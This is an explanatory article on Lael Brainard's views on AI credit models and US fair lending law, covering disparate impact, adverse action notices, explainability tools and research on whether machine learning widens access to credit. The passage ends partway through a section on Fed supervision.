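# Lael Brainard on algorithmic fairness and fair lending law in AI credit models

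## What did fair lending law require of a lender using an AI model?

Lael Brainard is an American economist who sat on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, from June 2014 to February 2023, and was vice chair for almost nine months at the end of that period, according to Federal Reserve History's *Lael Brainard*. She held that artificial intelligence could bring credit to people whom conventional scoring misses, but could also repeat past discrimination unless lenders and supervisors guarded against it. In *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?*, Brainard (2018) called the existing rules and supervision "a good place to start", so much of her position depends on what those rules were.

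The central fair lending law was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, and extended protection to people who receive public assistance or who have in good faith used their rights under federal consumer credit law. The act covers every part of a credit transaction, for businesses as well as consumers. Mortgage lenders also had to obey the Fair Housing Act, which also prohibits discrimination by family status and disability.

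ECOA is short, and the detail is in Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, and in an official commentary on that rule. Lenders paid close attention to the commentary because following it in good faith protected them from civil liability. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau edition in force when Brainard arrived (CFPB, 2014), the act and the regulation applied to all methods of judging credit, whether a person or a scoring system made the judgment. Lenders using machine learning models got no exemption and no separate rules.

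### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. It was illegal whether or not the lender consciously meant to discriminate. One example in the commentary is a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similar minority applicant.

A lender could not use a protected characteristic such as race or sex as a variable in a credit scoring system, however accurate the system was. The only exception was age, which a lender could use if the system was statistically sound and did not count old age against anyone.

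The commentary otherwise expresses little concern about scoring, because a scoring system generally treats all applicants alike. It identifies a danger when staff can use discretion on top of the score. Fed cases support this concern. Evans (2017), in *Keeping Fintech Fair*, described numerous cases in which bank employees charged minority borrowers more than comparably qualified borrowers. Typically the employees had broad freedom to set rates and fees and could earn more by charging more. (Carol Evans was the Fed's special counsel for fair lending, and she helped Brainard prepare the 2018 speech.) A model that sets the price by formula prevents that kind of abuse, but the data used in the formula can still be biased.

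### Disparate impact

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks a sufficient business justification or has a less harmful alternative. This was the harder problem for a lender using AI, because deleting race from the inputs does not solve it. Evans pointed out that data may look unrelated to race on its own but track it closely once a model combines it with other data. The combination then works as a proxy for the characteristic the lender left out. Under the commentary, neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged on this ground.

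ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on a listed basis but does not mention effects. The effects test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed workers to challenge job requirements that were neutral as written but fell more heavily on one race. Congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976 endorsed the same approach for credit. The Fed, which then wrote all the ECOA rules, relied on those reports alone when it added the test to Regulation B in 1977. The test later became part of section 1002.6(a). This history appears in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that deleted the test more than three years after Brainard left the Fed.

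Lawyers disagreed throughout her time there about whether committee reports could carry that much weight. The Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, but it had not ruled on ECOA. The argument against the test is that the Court looks for wording about effects in each statute, and ECOA has none. Procaccini (2013) argued that this reads a civil rights law too narrowly, and that a court should weigh the text together with the legislative history, the statute's purpose and the responsible agency's interpretation. On that reading, ECOA prohibits disparate impact. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit avoided the question in 2005 by assuming that such claims were possible.

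The doubt mattered less for banks because a CFPB bulletin listed disparate impact among the accepted ways of proving lending discrimination, and the bureau's examiners had procedures for detecting it. Mortgage lenders were subject to the Fair Housing Act in any case.

### The test step by step

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It uses Model A, but its analysts have also built Model B, which has nearly the same default rate.

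| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from Group 1 | 600 of 1,000 | 590 of 1,000 |
| Approved from Group 2 | 420 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Group 2 approval rate divided by Group 1 rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 4.0% | 4.1% |

**Is there a gap between the groups?** Model A approves 60 percent of Group 1 and 42 percent of Group 2, so Group 2's approval rate is 70 percent of Group 1's. The commentary refers to a "disproportionately negative impact" but gives no threshold for one. People who test credit models often use a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Model A falls below that threshold, and the lender would have had to approve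 480 people from Group 2 to meet it.

Model B passes the four-fifths test, but that test is a rule of thumb from another field, and passing it gave a lender no safe harbor under ECOA. Model B still leaves a gap of nine percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or denials. A lender that approves 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with an approval ratio of 0.84, but it denies the second group four times as often.

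Mortgage lenders generally had to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex under a separate disclosure law. For most other loans, Regulation B kept lenders from asking, so anyone running this calculation usually had to estimate group membership from information such as surnames and addresses.

**Does the practice meet a legitimate business need?** The commentary gives the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. This requirement may exclude more women and minority applicants, but the lender could probably keep it if income has a "demonstrable relationship" to creditworthiness at that level of credit. The invented lender would therefore use its own loans to show that applicants with low scores on Model A default more often, since the commentary made each lender responsible for validating its scoring system on its own data. Evans added that cost and profitability could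 be relevant. She also warned that the more speculative the link between a piece of data and creditworthiness, the higher the fair lending risk. Using bank account cash flow is therefore easier to defend than using where an applicant went to school.

**Could the lender meet that need as well with less disparity?** Switching from Model A to Model B would mean 80 more approvals in Group 2 and 10 fewer in Group 1. Total lending would rise from 1,020 loans to 1,090, and expected defaults from about 41 to about 45. A challenger would call Model B a less discriminatory alternative. The lender's best reply is that Model B does not perform "as well" because its default rate is a tenth of a percentage point higher. That reply looks weak because the lender would also gain about 66 loans that borrowers repay, though it might look stronger if margins were thin. The commentary did not specify how close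 an alternative had to come, or how hard lenders had to search for one before using a model.

If Model B did not exist and nobody could build anything like it, the lender might well keep Model A lawfully despite its ratio of 0.70, because a gap alone did not violate the law.

In 1976 the Senate committee offered employment cases as a guide for credit, particularly on who has to prove what. In those cases, the worker has to prove the gap in outcomes, and the employer has to prove the business need. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by pointing to a better alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

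How the lender got from Model A to Model B also mattered. It could not keep Model A and lower the passing score for Group 2, because that would be disparate treatment. It was safer to drop or replace a neutral input that added much to the gap but little to accuracy. In practice, disparate treatment and disparate impact often overlap, and Evans noted that many enforcement actions do not indicate which theory the government used.

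### Telling the applicant why

Fair lending law also set rules for the letter a lender sent to a refused applicant, known as an adverse action notice. These rules are in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B. The lender had 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant of its decision. If it refused, it had to give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days.

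The reasons had to be the principal ones and factors that the lender actually scored. The law set no fixed number, but the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. A lender could not leave out a main reason because it sounded odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the notice had to list it, even if the applicant would not see what it had to do with repaying a loan.

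Suppose an applicant is one of the 580 in Group 2 whom Model A rejects. The commentary describes a way for the lender to pick the reasons it gives. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Say this applicant got 10 points for overdraft history where those people averaged 35, and 20 points for existing debt where they averaged 28. The shortfall is 25 points for overdraft history and 8 for existing debt, so overdrafts are the main reason.

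- Not compliant: "You did not reach the qualifying score on our credit model."
- Compliant: "Number of overdrafts on your checking account; existing debt relative to income."

Under Regulation B, a lender cannot explain a denial just by stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or by citing its "internal standards or policies". But a notice that cites overdrafts need not tell the applicant how many are too many or why they count. Under the regulation's commentary, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A notice could therefore meet the legal standard and still leave the applicant with little idea what to change.

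The arithmetic above works because a traditional scorecard gives points for each factor separately. In many machine learning models, the weight of an overdraft may instead depend on income, the timing of paychecks and many other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. The commentary allowed lenders to use any method whose results were substantially similar, but they still had to give accurate reasons. Brainard took this to mean that lenders had to find some way to explain AI decisions.

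Section 615 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the US law on credit reports, required another notice whenever a lender refused credit based even partly on a credit report. If the lender had used a credit score, it had to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was among them. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) revised its model forms so that one letter could satisfy both laws, but the lender still had to report both the reasons for the refusal and the factors that lowered the score. These may have little to do with each other if the lender relied on Model A, which takes the score as one input among many.

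### Who wrote the rules and who enforced them

By the time Brainard joined the Board, the Fed no longer wrote most of these rules. Congress had moved that power to the CFPB in July 2011. The main exception was the rules for motor vehicle dealers, which the Fed still wrote. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the Fed's text without adding substantive duties. The CFPB also enforced ECOA against banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets and had authority over nonbank lenders generally.

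The Fed still examined state member banks, which are state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. Brainard wrote, in answers printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Lael Brainard and Sandra Thompson* (2022), that examiners checked whether these banks' credit policies were fair. When they found a pattern or practice of illegal discrimination, Fed staff referred the case to the Justice Department, which could bring an enforcement action. Congress had made such referrals mandatory in 1991 when an agency believed a lender was systematically discouraging or denying applications in violation of the act.

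Brainard was closer to this work than most governors. She told the senators that she had chaired the Board's Committee on Consumer and Community Affairs in 2017 and that Michelle Bowman took over in 2018. A Federal Reserve Board list from December 2020 shows Bowman and Brainard as the committee's only members. Neither role let Brainard rewrite Regulation B for banks, but she could influence how Fed examiners approached a state member bank's model and what guidance the Board gave banks on models in general. The Fed had little authority over an online lender with no bank charter unless the lender worked with a bank that the Fed supervised.

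## How did Brainard's view of algorithmic discrimination develop?

By September 2016, Brainard was warning that new kinds of data could put some groups of borrowers at an unfair disadvantage. She said this in *Perspectives on Fintech* (2016), an interview with the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. Some fintech (financial technology) firms were exploring whether to judge borrowers on alternative data such as education and social media use.

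Brainard was concerned that these data might have no proven link to creditworthiness and might correlate with characteristics that fair lending law protects. These concerns are much like two questions in a disparate impact case: whether there is a gap between groups and whether the lender has a business need. She did not ask whether the lender could use a less discriminatory alternative. She said that using the data "requires careful review to ensure legal compliance", but she did not call them illegal.

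She also worried about a "digital equivalent of redlining". Redlining originally meant refusing to lend in certain neighborhoods because of the race of the people who lived there. A lender could do something similar online if its data tracked where people lived or whom they knew. She was also concerned that fintech firms might instead reach underserved people only to sell them expensive loans.

Brainard (2016) repeated this passage almost word for word in *The opportunities and challenges of fintech*, delivered at a Fed conference in December 2016. She added that consumers might have no say over how firms used and shared their data, and no chance to check it for mistakes.

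### What "careful review" meant

Brainard did not explain how to carry out such a review, but Evans did in the 2017 staff article. Evans suggested general questions for lenders to ask early on and stressed that these did not replace a full legal analysis.

The review starts with the reason for using the data. Some lenders reportedly looked at whether an applicant's online contacts had poor credit histories. Even if this predicts default, it can penalize people for living in disadvantaged areas, whose condition often results from past segregation and redlining. Evans thought such data needed particular care.

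The lender should then check that the data are accurate and cover all kinds of consumers. Medical debts on credit reports, for example, had often been wrong. Social media data may overrepresent some groups and may stop being predictive once people's online habits change. A lender also has to test data for their intended purpose, because data that help catch fraud may be unsuitable for setting interest rates.

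Finally, Evans asked which applicants the lender would score with the new data. Utility bills could help someone with no credit history, but they could hurt a low-income household that falls behind every winter and catches up in spring. A lender can reduce this risk by using alternative data only for people it would otherwise refuse, which gives them a second chance without hurting anyone who already qualifies. The lender still has to check that the second-chance model is fair to the people it scores.

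### From data to models

In her next speech on the subject, *Where Do Consumers Fit in the Fintech Stack?*, Brainard (2017) focused instead on apps that recommend financial products. Some apps reportedly earned $100 to $700 each time a customer signed up for a recommended credit card. A customer might not know whether a card was at the top of the list because it suited them or because the card company had paid. Brainard wanted consumers to control their data and to receive "clear disclosure of the factors" behind a recommendation.

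She did not discuss fair lending in that speech, although the same technology can create fair lending problems. A few months earlier, Evans had described a bank that reportedly used predictive analytics to choose which credit card to show visitors to its website. A visitor might see only a card for people with average credit despite qualifying for a better one. If this happened more often to minority customers, clearer disclosure of the bank's fees would not fix the problem.

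In November 2018, Brainard turned to the AI models themselves, saying that nobody should assume they are free of bias "simply because they are automated" and depend less on people. People still choose a model's purpose and training data, so it can pick up their biases and those of their society.

Her example was an AI tool that a large employer, which she identified as Amazon only in an endnote, had tried to build for hiring software developers. The company trained the tool on the resumes of people it had successfully hired, most of them men, and the tool developed a bias against women. By Brainard's account, it even excluded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon later abandoned it. Evans had made almost the same point a year earlier with a hypothetical hiring model for engineers.

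The comparison with lending works best if a lender trains its model to copy the past decisions of its loan officers. Credit models more often predict whether a borrower will repay, which avoids some of the problem. If loan officers were too strict with one group, the members of that group who got loans may have repaid very well, and the model can learn from that. But the lender has no repayment record for the people it turned away, so past refusals still limit what the model can learn.

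### Race and the design of models

In *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services*, Brainard (2021) spoke more directly of racial bias in the data, racial gaps in access to credit and "discrimination by race". Her earlier warnings had referred to protected characteristics in general, and her main example in 2018 was about women.

Brainard also asked more of lenders in 2021 than in 2016, when she had wanted them to review questionable data. She now said that everyone involved had a responsibility to ensure "that AI is designed to promote equitable outcomes". She quoted Rayid Ghani, who had told a congressional task force that systems affecting people's lives must be built to increase equity as well as efficiency.

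Brainard did not define an equitable outcome. It could mean similar approval rates for each group, or similar error rates, and a model can achieve one without the other. Since the law ruled out a lower passing score for one race, she probably wanted lenders to look for something like Model B in the previous section's example before using Model A. That comes close to asking them to search for a less discriminatory alternative, though she never used that phrase.

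Brainard described three ways a model can become biased, including when developers train it on biased past decisions, as in the Amazon case. She said such a model may widen racial gaps in credit instead of narrowing them.

Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. As an example, Brainard cited a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined a program that the US health care system used to find patients who would need extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that to measure how sick the patient was. But the health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program wrongly rated Black patients as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. A lender might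 make a similar mistake by treating a customer's predicted profitability as a measure of creditworthiness.

Finally, a model can combine data into a proxy for race or sex. Brainard's example was online advertising for credit, where an algorithm may draw on someone's school, likes and browsing habits. She cited *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski et al., 2019), a test of Facebook's advertising tools. An advertiser could give Facebook a list of people, and Facebook would find similar users, whom it called a Lookalike audience. After a legal settlement over discrimination, Facebook introduced a more restricted version, called a Special Ad audience, for advertisers offering credit, jobs or housing.

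Sapiezynski and colleagues built their lists from North Carolina voter records, which include race. They gave Facebook a list of 10,000 Black voters, asked for a similar audience and estimated how many people from much larger lists were in it. The Lookalike audience contained 61 percent of a list of 900,000 Black voters but 16 percent of a list of 900,000 white voters. The Special Ad audience had a similar skew, perhaps slightly smaller, so Facebook's restrictions had done little to remove it.

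Most people in these audiences probably lived outside North Carolina, so the researchers called their results suggestive, not conclusive. Brainard likewise said only that the algorithms "may still result in bias and exclusion". The study also measured who might see an advertisement, not who gets a loan. Still, people who never see an offer may never apply, and a lender that compares only approval rates will not notice that they are missing.

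### What should a refused applicant learn?

Brainard was more consistent about explanations than about bias. In the 2016 interview with Consumer Compliance Outlook, she said that people generally have some sense of what affects a traditional credit score. With alternative scores, she said, consumers and even regulators might not know what information the lender used or what a consumer could change to get a better result.

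Evans gave a real example of factors that few people would expect to affect their credit. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit, a card company, had not told customers that a behavioral scoring model could reduce their credit limits. The model penalized customers for using their cards to pay for things like marriage counseling, therapy and tire repair.

In 2018, Brainard connected this concern to adverse action notices. A lender must know why it refused credit before it can give the reasons in a notice, and she said that complying with the notice rules "implies finding a way to explain AI decisions".

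Brainard thought notices were meant to make lending more transparent, promote fair lending by making lenders account for their decisions, and give people "actionable information" for improving their credit. In 2021, she again said that an explanation should help applicants see what steps they could take. She added in a footnote that it could also alert them to wrong information behind the refusal.

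The rules did not require lenders to give that much guidance. Brainard described the purpose of the notices but did not acknowledge how far the official commentary fell short of it or propose changing the commentary. To meet her aim, a lender would have to write "three overdrafts in the past six months" where "overdraft history" might satisfy the law.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

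By 2021 Brainard had a clearer idea of how a lender might explain its model, and she distinguished between two approaches. One is to use an interpretable model, which lets developers "look under the hood" and see how much weight each piece of data has and how it affects the result. The scorecard in the previous section is a simple example.

A black box model has to be explained from the outside, by changing the inputs, observing how the output changes and using the results to build a simpler model of the original. Brainard warned that such post hoc explanations "may not always be accurate or reliable".

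SHAP, a common tool for this, divides a model's result among its inputs. In an invented example, a typical approved applicant scores 700 and the passing score is 670. Frequent overdrafts alone would reduce the score to 680, and irregular paychecks alone would reduce it to 690. An applicant with both problems scores 600, because the model subtracts another 70 points for the combination.

SHAP averages each problem's effect over both possible orders. Overdrafts subtract 20 points if they come first and 90 if they come second, so their share is 55. Irregular paychecks subtract 10 or 80, so their share is 45. The two shares add up to the full 100 points.

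The arithmetic is correct, but it could mislead the applicant. Fixing either problem would be enough to pass, since the score would be 690 without the overdrafts and 680 with regular paychecks. But the applicant is 70 points short and neither share is that large, so both problems appear to need fixing. A lender could therefore list both reasons accurately and still not give the practical help that Brainard wanted.

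Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Brainard cited, had a more basic objection. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that trying to explain black boxes would perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should build interpretable models from the start. If a simple explanation always matched the black box, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead. If it does not always match, some applicants will receive the wrong reasons.

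Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), organizations would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions under such a rule. The main question for a lender is whether it would lose accuracy by switching to an interpretable model, which it can test by building both kinds of model on its own loan data.

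Brainard did not go as far as Rudin. She replied, in effect, that how well a bank needs to understand a model depends on what the model is for. A bank might use an opaque model to check the results of its main one, where the worst outcome is that an employee has to ask extra questions. It needs to understand a model much better if the model makes decisions automatically. The intended reader of an explanation also matters, since one that helps a developer with a doctorate may be useless to a compliance officer.

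This is a reasonable answer for risk management, but not a complete one for consumer lending, where someone who is refused a loan is affected directly and has a legal right to the reasons. Brainard's own arguments seem to favor interpretable models here, but she left banks to work out when they needed one and when a post hoc explanation was acceptable.

Research on credit models from 2025 and 2026 suggests that her caution was justified. The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit may depend partly on chance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a way to check this for a model that predicts credit card default. The researchers trained 100 versions of the model from different random starting points, used SHAP to rank the inputs in each version, and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score would mean that a refused applicant might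 have received different reasons if the lender had trained its model from a different starting point.

A high figure would be reassuring but not sufficient, because the rankings are for the whole model, while a notice has to explain one person's refusal. All 100 explanations could also be wrong in the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) focuses on whether the stated reasons are the real ones. If they are not, a lender could give a harmless reason when the true basis was a protected characteristic, and the notice would no longer discourage discrimination. As the title indicates, the criteria for judging this can disagree, so a method that does well on one may do badly on another. Researchers were also still developing other methods, such as the one in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), for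 models that combine many small decision trees.

### Disparate impact and the 2022 nomination

Much of what Brainard described was disparate impact, but she rarely used that legal term. In her November 2018 speech, it appears only in a quotation from a 2016 Treasury report, which warned that algorithms "carry the risk of disparate impact in credit outcomes". In 2021 she described how apparently neutral data can lead to worse results for one race, again without using the term herself.

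This may not mean much, because she was speaking to general and academic audiences, and Evans, who used the term freely, helped with both speeches. But Brainard also avoided the hardest question in a disparate impact case, which is how much accuracy or profit a lender should give up for a smaller gap between groups.

Brainard did not mention algorithmic bias in the written answers she gave senators in January 2022, when the Senate was considering her nomination as vice chair, and none of their written questions to her was about it. In the answers, printed by the Senate Banking Committee, she told Senators Sherrod Brown and Raphael Warnock, in nearly identical words, that when the Fed examined state member banks, it looked for policies that did "not prevent any creditworthy consumer from getting access to credit" and did not discriminate in pricing or redline neighborhoods by race or ethnicity.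 When Senator Thom Tillis asked how the Fed should regulate fintech companies that offer banking services, she answered that similar activities with similar risks should face similar rules, whatever kind of company carries them out.

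## Does the evidence support her case that supervised AI could widen access to credit?

Brainard's case for AI lending starts with the cost of making a small loan. In *FinTech and the Search for Full Stack Financial Inclusion*, Brainard (2018) recalled from her work on microcredit three decades earlier that small businesses were so expensive to reach and assess that they paid interest rates many times higher than established businesses in cities. If a lender spends $200 assessing a $1,000 loan, it has to earn back a fifth of the loan before it makes a profit. Automated underwriting reduces that cost. She cited evidence that automated lenders cost less to run than storefront payday lenders, but noted that the evidence did not address what borrowers paid.

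The other half of her case is that a lender using data beyond credit reports may be able to assess people whose credit files are thin or missing. In 2021, Brainard cited CFPB estimates that about 26 million Americans were credit invisible, meaning they had no credit record, and that another 19.4 million had too little recent credit history to get a score. Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than white consumers to be in either group.

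### How many people have no credit score?

The larger of those figures, from a 2015 CFPB report on 2010 data, was badly wrong. Kambara and a colleague corrected it in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (2025). The original sample left out credit records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the report treated people with those records as if they had no credit record.

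| US adults | 2010, original estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 25.9 million | 13.5 million | 7.0 million |
| Record but no score | 19.4 million | 29.7 million | about 25 million |
| Total without a score | about 45 million | about 43 million | about 32 million |

When Brainard spoke in January 2021, the number of credit invisible people was about a quarter of the figure she gave. A weaker form of her premise still holds, because about 32 million adults had no credit score. Most of them had some kind of credit record, so lenders might be able to assess some of them by making better use of existing files. Other files contain only debts in collection, which is a different problem from having no history.

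Kambara gave no new breakdown by race. Brainard's statement about Black and Hispanic consumers may well still be true, but it is based on the uncorrected numbers.

Brainard herself had doubts about whether new lenders were reaching people outside the mainstream. In October 2018, she noted that fintech lenders' share of new US personal loans had grown from 1 percent in 2010 to nearly a third by mid-2017. But only around 10 percent of their loans went to subprime borrowers (people with low credit scores), compared with 14 percent for the whole personal loan market. This suggests that fintech lenders were mostly competing for customers who could already borrow, though the comparison does not measure lending to people with no credit score.

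### More approvals

The best recent test is *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. Zhao and Cochran combined credit bureau records with bank account data for about 425,000 people who opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019. They built models to predict who would default within a year. Some used logistic regression, the usual method for credit scorecards, and others used XGBoost, a common machine learning method.

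Zhao and Cochran simulated lenders that approve people whose predicted risk of default is below a cutoff. A mainstream lender would probably use a cutoff of about 3 percent, and a subprime lender 7 percent. Each gap in this table is their approval rate for white people minus their rate for Black and Hispanic people, whom they combined into one group.

| | Logistic regression, credit data | Machine learning, credit data | Machine learning, credit and bank account data |
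|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, 3% cutoff | 65.2% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Gap between groups, 3% cutoff | 12.3 points | 11.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Share of defaulters approved, 3% cutoff | 12.4% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| Approved, 7% cutoff | 81.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Gap between groups, 7% cutoff | 7.4 points | 7.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Share of defaulters approved, 7% cutoff | 31.8% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

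At the 3 percent cutoff, machine learning and bank account data together raised approvals by 3 percentage points, and most of that came from machine learning. This result seems to count against Brainard's emphasis on new data, though the study could not test how such data would affect the people she had most in mind. Only about 2,000 people in the sample had no traditional credit score, too few for reliable results, and everyone in the sample had managed to open a credit account.

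The cutoff matters because a more accurate model lowers its risk estimates for some people and raises them for others. A strict lender finds more people it can safely approve, but one that already accepts high risks may mostly find customers it should have refused, so its approvals barely change.

Some groups gained much more than the average. For people with recent serious credit problems, approvals at the 3 percent cutoff rose from 8.5 percent under logistic regression to 15 percent with machine learning and bank account data. But for people with incomes of $51,000 or less, adding bank account data to the machine learning model reduced approvals from 43 to 42 percent.

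For people with no score, Zhao and Cochran could only estimate how many a lender might be able to assess from bank accounts alone. Their estimate of 18 million to 40 million adults used the CFPB's uncorrected percentages. For the upper figure, they assumed that about 80 percent of people without scores have usable bank data. Applying that share to the corrected total for 2020 would give about 26 million. Lenders might still score many of these people and then refuse them as too risky.

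Newer evidence also covers small businesses, where Brainard's argument began. In a 2025 study, FinRegLab found that adding cash-flow data to the owner's credit score and other traditional information improved default predictions for every segment of borrowers.

Older results from Upstart, an online lending company, showed much larger gains. The CFPB had given it a no-action letter in 2017, on condition that it test its model's effects on consumers. Upstart used machine learning and data on education and employment, and compared its results with those of a hypothetical traditional model. According to the CFPB's 2019 *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average annual interest rates 16 percent lower. It approved people with FICO credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often.

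Those numbers warrant caution because Upstart ran the simulations itself, the CFPB did not replicate them, and the size of the gain depends on how good the hypothetical model was. Applicants with incomes under $50,000 were 13 percent more likely to be approved, about half the overall gain.

### Smaller gaps between groups

A model can approve more people from every group without narrowing the gaps between groups. Upstart reported that approvals rose 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group it tested. If a traditional model approved 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, raising both rates by 27 percent would bring them to about 51 and 25 percent. The gap would grow from 20 points to about 25.

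Zhao and Cochran's results are somewhat better on this measure. At the 3 percent cutoff, machine learning with bank account data raised approvals from 56.7 to 60.7 percent for Black and Hispanic people, and from 69.0 to 71.9 percent for white people. The gap narrowed by about a tenth at that cutoff, but did not narrow at the 7 percent cutoff.

Earlier studies disagreed about how far a better algorithm could widen access to credit. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied why credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers. They attributed up to 70 percent of this difference in accuracy to thin or noisy credit records. A machine learning model trained on the same records improved predictions only modestly and could not close the gap.

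The 2025 results are more encouraging, though they come from a sample with unusually good credit files. Zhao and Cochran measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of borrowers by risk. The traditional model scored 0.846 for Black and Hispanic people and 0.870 for white people. With machine learning and bank account data, the scores were 0.874 and 0.886, so the difference fell by about half. The approval gap changed much less, which suggests that inaccurate scoring explains only part of that gap. Groups also differ in income, debt and past defaults, and a more accurate model will pick up those differences.

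A lending model can approve more borrowers in every group and still widen the gap in interest rates between groups. Andreas Fuster and colleagues, in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), compared traditional and machine learning models on US mortgage data. Koide (2022) reported in *AI for good* that the machine learning model was only 1.4 percent more accurate than a standard logistic regression. The machine learning model would have approved slightly more people in every group, with larger gains for Black borrowers. But it spread borrowers over a wider range of predicted risks, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to get a much lower risk estimate. If lenders set interest rates by predicted risk, the gap in rates between groups would therefore grow.

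Outside testing showed why Upstart's 2019 figures were not conclusive. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns about Upstart's use of education data, concluding that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores. That December, it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model independently.

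The firm's last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found that no individual input appeared to be a close proxy for race, sex or national origin, although the tests could not detect proxies that the model created by combining inputs. Differences in interest rates were too small to need further review under the firm's method, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. This is consistent with Upstart's 2019 results, because a company can approve more Black applicants than a traditional lender would and still approve them less often than white applicants. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported that Upstart called the problem industry-wide and blamed decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

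Relman Colfax also found a less discriminatory alternative that was probably viable. This led to a real-life version of the argument over Model A and Model B in the first section. The firm reasoned that any measure of a model's accuracy is uncertain, so an alternative that performs within the margin of error should count as good enough. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate, and they never agreed. The firm accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders would then rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. Upstart adopted nearly all the firm's other recommendations.

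### Loans that borrowers repay

In October 2018, Brainard said that credit is useful only if people can repay it on time and stabilize their finances. Approval rates don't measure either outcome, and a lender can always raise them by approving riskier borrowers.

Zhao and Cochran did not find that pattern. At the 3 percent cutoff, machine learning approved more applicants overall but a smaller share of those who went on to default. About 2.25 percent of their sample defaulted, so 100,000 similar applicants would include about 2,250 defaulters. At that cutoff, replacing logistic regression with machine learning, on credit data alone, would mean about 2,480 more approvals and 26 fewer loans to people who default. At the 7 percent cutoff, it would add only about 170 approvals but prevent about 105 loans to people who default. For subprime lenders, the main benefit is therefore avoiding loans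 that fail.

This is probably the strongest evidence for Brainard's case, though it covers only the first year of each loan. Default is also a narrow measure of harm. Brainard cited a CFPB finding that 80 percent of payday loans were rolled over or followed by another loan within 14 days. Someone who keeps borrowing to pay off the last loan may never default, and a model trained to predict default could rate that person as a good customer.

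Bank account data might reveal this kind of strain. In one study Brainard cited, low- and moderate-income families had incomes at least 25 percent above or below their average for five months of the year, which a credit report would not show. This may be why adding bank data reduced approvals for lower-income people in the 2025 study. Adding the data also reduced the share of defaulters who were approved, so some of those refusals may have spared people a loan they could not afford.

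### The supervision she wanted

Brainard's support for AI lending depended on controls. In November 2018, she relied first on the Fed's model risk guidance, SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, meaning review by qualified people who had not built the model and had a real chance to find fault with it. If reviewers could not fully evaluate a model, they might recommend using it more cautiously or adding safeguards.

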